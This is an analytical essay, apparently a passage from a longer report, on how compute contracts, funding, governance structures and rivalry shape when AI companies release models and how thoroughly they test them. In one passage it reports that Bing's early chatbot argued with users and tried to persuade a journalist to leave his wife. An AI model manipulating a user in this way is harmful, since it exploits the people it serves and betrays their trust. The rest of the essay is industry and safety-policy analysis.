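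Amazon put up $50 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, and Nvidia and SoftBank put up $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing or chips to OpenAI, so nearly two thirds of the money came from companies that earn more when OpenAI buys more compute. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI listing on a stock exchange or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so under those terms only the milestone would release the money this year.

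### Compute bought years ahead

Anthropic's share sale produced the most detailed public figures on this cycle. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, when it had far fewer customers.

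A company that buys too little compute in advance has to pay more for it later. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million on $11.6 billion in the second quarter. These figures come from its amended prospectus of 2 November, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Expensive compute contributed to the loss, but so did a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

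Buying too much compute could bankrupt an AI company. In February 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute for one year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company.

Anthropic has nevertheless promised to spend $630 billion under seven contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which finds that the company could not cancel about 70% of that spending. Published totals differ because some come from earlier drafts and some include spending that Anthropic may never have to make, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a lower figure for cloud services alone.

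| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | A decade of spending, from a confidential draft seen by Reuters | IBTimes UK |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing only | Kahn |
| 26 October | Up to $807 billion | Commitments plus possible spending, as estimated by MarketWatch | IBTimes UK |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven service and equipment contracts | Tully |
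| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases | Rijo |

The November total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may owe under contracts without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Most of the money is due years from now, but Anthropic expects to pay $70 billion in the first 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

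Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. At the end of June 2026, they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

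Investors react quickly when growth slows. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that some investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing its finances in the autumn. In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz links the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer. If he is right, a few months with a weaker model cost Anthropic revenue, even though Google's late flagship did no lasting harm to Google's place in the rankings.

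AI companies can also increase revenue without making their models more capable. In September, Anthropic cut the cost of a typical task by about 40% with Claude Opus 5.5, partly through a lower price. OpenAI's advertising trial reached annualised sales of $100 million in under six weeks. A company short of money might therefore assign its best engineers to cheaper models or better adverts, which could even slow the race towards AGI. However, it would probably reinvest much of the money in compute.

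### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose a company has roughly Anthropic's finances in the autumn of 2026. It earns $17 billion a quarter and owes $70 billion for compute over the next year, in equal instalments. Its other costs are an assumed $6 billion a quarter. It has just finished a model that would raise revenue by 25% each quarter, but it wants six more months for safety tests. Revenue stays flat during the delay, then grows as originally planned.

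| Quarter | Revenue on time | Revenue if delayed | Costs either way | Surplus on time | Surplus if delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.3bn | $17.0bn | $23.5bn | −$2.3bn | −$6.5bn |
| 2 | $26.6bn | $17.0bn | $23.5bn | $3.1bn | −$6.5bn |
| 3 | $33.2bn | $21.3bn | $23.5bn | $9.7bn | −$2.3bn |
| 4 | $41.5bn | $26.6bn | $23.5bn | $18.0bn | $3.1bn |
| Year | $122.5bn | $81.8bn | $94.0bn | $28.5bn | −$12.2bn |

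The delay costs the company $41 billion in revenue over the year. About two thirds of this loss comes after the model is released, because the company is still two quarters behind where it would have been. Under fixed contracts, it saves nothing on compute during the delay. If it could rent compute by the month and use half as much during those six months, it would save $17.5 billion, more than the revenue it lost in that time.

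A company with Anthropic's cash could survive this. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). It then received about $79 billion from its listing and planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. Together, these sums come to about $237 billion, and the deficit in the example would use up 5% of that. If customers also left during the delay, and revenue fell by 10% in each of the first two quarters before growing again, the deficit would be about $26 billion, or 11% of the total.

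The same delay would be harder to afford a few years later, when a company that had counted on rapid growth to cover its compute payments would have less cash and a larger bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

A company that holds back a finished model gives up the sales that model would have made, whereas one that slows training can use some of the chips to serve customers. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so slowing research might raise its revenue at first, though the gain would fade as rivals' models improved. Fixed payments therefore give a company more reason to release a finished model than to start the next one immediately.

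### The Gulf memo

In July 2025, Wired published a message Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff about taking money from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the message, he acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he was not thrilled about it, but that the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

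His reasoning closely follows the claim that competition changes what leaders do. He wrote that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. Anthropic had tried and failed to stop AI companies from seeking Gulf money and building there, so it would now be at a disadvantage if it alone refused the money.

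Amodei kept part of the principle. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because a government with the chips on its own soil could use them or threaten to cut them off. He wanted investors to get a financial return but no control, though he recognised that those who might fund the next round would have some influence even without a vote. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise on those terms, and to refuse if investors asked for more.

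Even before the memo, the principle was narrower than it seemed. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. But the largest block of shares went to a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Anthropic first sought $5 billion, raised its target to $10 billion because investor demand was so strong, and eventually raised $13 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Qatar's contribution is not public. Given the demand from other investors, Anthropic could probably have reached its original target without Qatar, although Amodei was thinking about much larger sums in later rounds.

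That same week, Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies with majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a few per cent of the roughly $5 billion a year Anthropic was then making. Anthropic accepted that loss for its position on authoritarian governments, but Amodei was not willing to give up access to what he thought might be tens of billions in capital.

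The memo is better evidence than most public statements because Amodei was explaining a decision to colleagues who might object. In it, he changes his position and gives competition as the reason. The memo can't prove that Anthropic would have fallen behind without the money.

### Competition for staff

Large compute budgets also raise the value of the people who know how to use them. In June 2025, Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta, denied receiving such a bonus. But The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down a four-year offer from Meta worth about $125 million, then accepted when Zuckerberg doubled it.

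Such an offer can make commercial sense. Deitke's package comes to about $62 million a year. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, so a researcher who made that equipment 0.1% more productive would be worth $72 million a year. Meta could not know in advance which researchers would achieve this, and much of the equipment serves its existing apps. Still, even extraordinary pay is a small part of the budget of a company that spends this much on equipment.

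Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told employees in a message published by Wired that losing staff to Meta felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He promised to reconsider pay, but Amodei told the Big Technology podcast that Anthropic would not match individual offers because doing so would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. He said that many of his staff had turned Meta down. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of staff hired at least two years earlier, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

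Researchers want more than money. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that recruits were asking for the fewest people to manage and the most chips. A company that cut its research compute to slow down might therefore lose researchers to one that did not. But competition for staff can also reward caution if enough good researchers care about it, because some leave companies they think are careless. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He now leads a safety team at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

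### OpenAI's profit cap and the board that dismissed Altman

Donors gave OpenAI about $135 million in its early years as a non-profit. In 2019 it concluded that it would need billions for compute and staff, more than donations would cover. It set up a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and later investors were to have lower caps. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

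On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Formally, the structure had worked as intended, since a board with no duty to maximise profit had removed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

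Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Many had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computing power to run it. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled little more than a name and some contracts. Observer reports that Amodei turned down a proposal during the crisis to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman then left the board.

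It is unclear whether this was a case of profit defeating safety, as people often describe it. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. A board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it will struggle to oversee safety, so the explanations based on trust and safety overlap. Employees may also have supported Altman because they trusted him, or because the board explained its decision badly.

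### The 2025 recapitalisation

The profit cap lasted until investors had enough influence to remove it. When SoftBank agreed to lead OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025, it kept the right to cut its contribution by at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed that the non-profit give up control. Former employees, charities and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, had to approve any deal. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

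OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, and Microsoft had 27%, as NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* also reports. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On safety questions, the directors must consider the mission, not profit.

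SoftBank's condition is good evidence that the need for money changed OpenAI's structure, because the contract set a financial cost for missing the deadline. The attorneys general also changed the outcome, which they could do because OpenAI had started as a charity. The non-profit has kept control so far, but how independently it will use that control is less certain, since most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

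### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic splits control between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust should have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The seven founders hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use this share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide.

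Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9% and cannot win a vote against the founders, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes. When most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear. The board will then divide into three groups that face election in different years, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

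The Trust's directors could dismiss Amodei, and the founders could not vote those directors out with their special share alone. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares for votes on certain matters, which gives them a formal role in some disputes, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to overturn their board's decision. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety.

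| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, from October 2025 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The non-profit's own board | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust chooses a majority, and the founders can decide the rest |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The non-profit's board | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The board |
| What outside investors can do | Withhold money, or hire the staff | Withhold money, or sell shares | Withhold money, sell shares, or vote with 49.9% |
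| Who can overrule the mission's guardians | Staff, in practice | Staff might be able to by leaving | Founders and employees together |
| Known effect so far | Altman's removal for five days | The non-profit has kept control | No public case of the Trust blocking a decision |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make such a company's directors weigh its public purpose. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue over the harm, but not to enforce the company's duty to consider the public. The duty mainly protects cautious directors against shareholders who would prefer profit.

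There is no public case of the Trust blocking a decision, and it is hard to tell why. The trustees may have influenced decisions privately, or Amodei may never have proposed anything they opposed. The trustees may also have learned from OpenAI that firing a popular chief executive can fail even when the board has the legal right to do it.

### How much freedom the leaders have

Anthropic's founders are well protected from shareholders. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors still bought more shares than Anthropic had originally planned to sell, and paid $83 each, above the expected maximum of $78. Apparently, they either accepted the founders' freedom or did not expect to lose much money because of it.

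Anthropic also had less immediate need for money than its fundraising suggests. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by thezvi. With the proceeds of its listing and private share sales, it could make more than three years of compute payments at the coming year's rate even with no revenue, though it would have other expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic's leaders will find it hard to blame a shortage of cash if they release a model before its tests are complete.

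A company that commits to pay $895 billion and then says the payments force it to hurry has created much of that pressure itself. The best defence of such commitments is that chips are scarce, and rivals may buy them if a company waits. Anthropic's expensive third quarter partly supports this. However, a company worried mainly about scarcity could look for contracts with more rights to delay, cancel or resell capacity, even at a higher price, so that it stays free to slow down.

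Meta is a stronger counterexample to the idea that companies hurry mainly because they need outside capital. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and its advertising business pays for most of its AI work. Yet he made some of the industry's largest job offers and worried more about building too slowly than about wasting money. Google's founders also control a majority of its votes, and Google released new models in quick succession this autumn. Rivalry or a belief in AGI can evidently make a company hurry without any pressure from investors.

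Even founders who hold a majority of votes can't make customers stay or make anyone buy new shares or bonds. Digitec reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic just below investment grade, which would make borrowing more expensive. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also depend on borrowed money to build the data centres it has reserved. If slower growth at Anthropic worried their lenders, that capacity could arrive late or cost more. Staff who own shares would also lose money, and some might leave.

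These limits are tighter in some years than others. In late 2026, Anthropic has enough cash to delay a model by six months, and its founders have enough votes to approve the delay. Once Anthropic is paying the full cost of its largest compute contracts, the same delay could require money from new investors, unless revenue has grown roughly as fast as the company hopes.

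## How rivals' moves change products and release dates

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held the finished model back for more than six months and launched it in March 2023. At the time of the delay, Anthropic had about 50 employees and far less money than it has now. Outsiders can compare the timing of only a few product decisions this closely with a rival's move. The table lists the main ones.

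| Company | Rival's move or position | Decision | What gave way | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Stopped holding Claude back | Its reluctance to start a race | Claude, March 2023 |
| Google | ChatGPT, November 2022 | "Code red", December 2022 | Other teams' work and some review standards | Bard, March 2023 |
| Microsoft | Google's dominance of search | Put OpenAI's technology into Bing | Further training that OpenAI had advised | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 |
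| OpenAI | Gemini 3, November 2025 | "Code red", December 2025 | Advertising and several agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Anthropic's coding tools | Narrower focus, March 2026 | Lower-priority projects | A plan for one combined desktop app |

### Keeping Claude in the lab

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei knew in the summer of 2022 that releasing Claude could make Anthropic rich and famous. He held it back for internal safety testing because he feared starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

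In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public release and began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. According to NDTV, Amodei later told a podcast that Anthropic waited until another company released a model, decided that the arms race had begun, and then felt free to release its own. Neither account mentions a test that Claude had to pass before release.

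Amodei called Anthropic's 2022 decision to delay its launch "very commercially expensive" and said the company had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. Perrigo puts the likely loss in the billions of dollars. Amodei could not have known that at the time, because few people expected ChatGPT to be so popular. Anthropic, with 50 people, might also have struggled to serve the tens of millions of users that ChatGPT attracted. His decision shows that a leader can turn down a tempting launch, but it is weaker evidence that he would do so again now that he knows how much Anthropic may have lost.

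Amodei thinks the world probably gained a few months. It may have gained less, because a company that hears about a rival's strong unreleased model has a reason to hurry its own.

### Google's code red

When ChatGPT appeared, Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back, partly because chatbots could produce falsehoods and abuse that would damage its name. Chatbots also gave people less reason to click on adverts, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, as Grant and Metz reported in December 2022.

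That month, Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, changed the work of many groups. Google moved teams from research, Trust and Safety (which normally works to prevent harm) and other departments to help develop and release AI products. By January it planned to unveil more than 20 products during the year, according to Deccan Herald. It had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

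Google's pre-release product scores give the clearest evidence of a lower standard. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told colleagues that a "fairness" score of 80 or 85%, instead of 99%, might be enough for a launch. Engineers still had to reach 100% on some other measures, such as child safety. Bloomberg reported this in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), carried by Insurance Journal, after reviewing internal documents and speaking to 18 current and former workers.

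One Google employee who tested Bard, the company's new chatbot, found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another wrote "please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai said that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an "experiment".

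It is less clear how much the code red changed the launch date. In 2025, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because it still had many problems (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, Bard came out at roughly that time. The internal record is better evidence that Google accepted a worse product than that it launched earlier.

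Some weaknesses in Google's safeguards also predated ChatGPT. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in late 2020 and early 2021. Ethics reviews of most products were still voluntary in 2023, according to two employees. A stronger review system might have withstood the same competitive pressure better.

### Microsoft's attack on search

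Microsoft was planning a chatbot before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees warned that the technology behind Microsoft's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to a New York Times article excerpted by apicciano in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. In early 2023, OpenAI advised Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

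Microsoft launched the chatbot that February anyway. It argued with early users and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems to have wanted a race with Google more than he was forced into one. "A race starts today," he said at the launch of the new Bing, as quoted in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reports that he also wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Google dominated search, so Microsoft had little market share to lose and much to gain. If Microsoft had waited a few months, it would have missed an opportunity but probably lost few of its existing customers.

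In March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues by email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term because it started first, sometimes by only weeks.

Bing's chatbot is a fair test of Schillace's theory, since it launched about six weeks before Bard. Bing's traffic rose by 15% at first, and people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in a week. But before the end of the year, Nadella was describing his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). ChatGPT supports the theory better, because it came out about ten weeks before Bing's chatbot and had 800 million weekly users three years later. A short lead can evidently matter a great deal or hardly at all,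 so an executive who always assumes it matters a great deal will often give up testing time without gaining an advantage.

### OpenAI changes direction twice

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 and put it into Search on the first day, which worried OpenAI. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI postponed its advertising plans, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for shopping and healthcare. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI would delay these projects rather than scrap them.

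In the memo, Altman also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI was already evaluating this model when Altman wrote the memo, so the code red cannot have produced it, but may have affected the release date or the final days of work.

The order also delayed some projects. A rival's success led OpenAI to put off advertising, which would have brought in money, and agents that act for their users, which carry risks that an ordinary chatbot does not. The delay to advertising was short, and OpenAI was running its advertising trial by the following spring.

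By then, OpenAI was more worried about Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $25 billion at the end of February 2026, while Anthropic's had passed $19 billion, nearly three times its level at the end of 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude models that write software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, had made the company the usual choice for businesses.

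In March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company could not miss the moment "because we are distracted by side quests", according to Quartz. OpenAI would concentrate on coding and business customers, and Altman and Mark Chen, the research chief, were deciding what to cut. "We are very much acting as if it's a code red," she said, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. OpenAI also planned to merge ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its web browser Atlas into one desktop app. AI Central notes that Anthropic already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in a single app.

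Within four months, OpenAI had shifted its focus towards its consumer chatbot in response to Google, and towards programmers and businesses in response to Anthropic. Evans (2026) argues that the side projects had been attempts to find something more durable than a model that rivals can match. If so, cutting them could leave OpenAI more exposed the next time a competitor releases a better model. But current and former employees said that trying to do everything had made the company's strategy hard to follow, so a well-run company might have cut some of those projects even without competition.

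### Days instead of months

In early 2023, Altman called Google's new willingness to take risks "disappointing". He promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models grew more powerful, according to *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023).

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that once took several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some now got less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this reckless and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

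Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to time saved by automated tests. The reply has some merit, since a thousand automated tests running overnight may find more problems than a few people typing questions for a month, and an update to a familiar model needs less work than GPT-4 did. The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how thorough it was.

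Automation does not answer all of the criticism. OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model that is still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. The tests also had a gap. Testers can fine-tune a model, or train it further, on material about biological weapons, for example, to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result from such a test for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. These tests take preparation and skilled people, so developers facing a short deadline are likely to drop them first.

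Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, as it had said of Bard. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Until a report appears, customers and rivals cannot tell whether the company tested the model carefully, though a late report does not prove that it skipped the tests.

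In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly to allow more safety testing, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Days before the planned release, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic was keeping pace with rivals who were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The team offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours, but he told them that they would do a bad job and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared.

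So a company in a close race could still pause to check, but Amodei called this brief delay "painful". Less than three years earlier, Anthropic had held back the first Claude for most of a year.

OpenAI also paused training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gave details of the pause in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026). Three months later, OpenAI had the second-best model on the Intelligence Index, so the pause did no obvious lasting damage to its position.

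### Four models in seven weeks

Google made four releases in seven weeks this autumn, or roughly one every two weeks. A company that kept up this pace and tested each model for six months would have 13 models in testing at any time. A model that matched its rivals when it was finished would be six months out of date when it went on sale. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leaders in early December, so customers could download something better for free by the time the tested model was released.

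That arithmetic explains why nobody tests every model for six months any more, but the problem is smaller than the calculation implies. Developers often make several models from the same base, varying their size or how much computation they use per answer. Once testers have studied the first one carefully, the others need less work, so testers might spend months on each new base and days on each variant.

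Outside testers would still have trouble keeping up. If a team needs three weeks to examine a model properly, four models would take it 12 weeks, so Google alone would have needed two teams working almost without a break. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the same period and probably went to many of the same specialists.

It is uncertain how far rivals caused Google's burst of releases. The company had missed its summer date for a flagship model, so some of the autumn's releases may have been overdue work. But the lead on the Intelligence Index changed twice within weeks, and a company with a stronger model ready had an obvious reason to release it before another rival released its own.

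### What the race rewarded

Before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind was best known for programs that mastered games and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would have preferred AI to solve more scientific problems before becoming a mass-market product. After Google's code red, the company's plans centred on new products and a search engine with a chatbot.

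Science also became a lower priority at OpenAI, though the evidence is less clear. The company delayed its healthcare agents in December 2025, and Evans counts medical research among the side projects it was turning away from in March 2026. But a healthcare agent may be closer to a consumer product than to a laboratory tool, and Simo had not yet told staff which projects the company would drop.

Customer demand explains much of the focus on coding, even without competition. In early 2025, coding made up 37% of job-related conversations with Claude, followed by arts and media at about 10%. Programmers can check an answer by running it, and their employers will pay for the time saved, whereas a drug company may wait years to learn whether a prediction was useful. A developer with no competitors would probably have sold coding tools too, but it could have kept more of its researchers on slower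 problems. Rivals made the choice more urgent, as OpenAI found when Anthropic's coding business began to catch up with its own.

Although companies chose to build chatbots and coding agents, general-purpose models have still produced important results in mathematics and computer science this year. Selling those products may have paid for these scientific advances faster than a company devoted to science could have.

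### Lower prices and earlier warnings

Competition also made the products cheaper. In June 2025, less than two months after releasing its o3 model, OpenAI cut the price by 80% and said it had found more efficient ways to run the model. These savings made the cut affordable, but a company with no rivals could have kept much more of them as profit. Anthropic faced just as much competition when it cut its price with Claude Opus 5.5.

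Google's code red removed obstacles as well as safeguards. Engineers had struggled to access the company's most advanced models, and some had tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbot, told Bloomberg he saw positive changes from the pressure. Some employees also thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

Early release can reveal faults and uses that a company has missed. A week after launching the new Bing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot or provoke answers outside its intended tone. The company also said it had not fully expected people to use a search engine for social entertainment. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft updated the service several times in response to users' complaints.

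Testers could probably have found the first problem without the public, since one tester can ask 15 questions in an afternoon, and OpenAI had already advised more training. The second problem is a better argument for early release, because a small team may never think of what millions of people will try.

This way of learning works for faults that users notice, report and survive. It would have been useless against the danger that worried Anthropic's staff in February 2025, which was that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A person who got that help would have no reason to tell the developer.

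## Why companies put automated AI research first

Programmers buy AI coding tools to build apps and websites, but the companies that sell the tools also use them to build their next models. Much of the daily work of AI research is writing code, running experiments and finding out why some fail. A company that improves its coding model to win customers can therefore use the better model in its own research.

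In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. The company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune. A month earlier, Clark had estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, Axios reported.

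### How a small difference grows

Suppose two companies start level, with the same research speed. One then raises its speed by 5% every month, and the other by 10%. The table shows their progress in months of work at the starting speed.

| Time since the start | Progress at 5% | Progress at 10% | How long the slower company needs to catch up to that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.8 | 7.7 | 3 weeks |
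| 12 months | 15.9 | 21.4 | 3 months |
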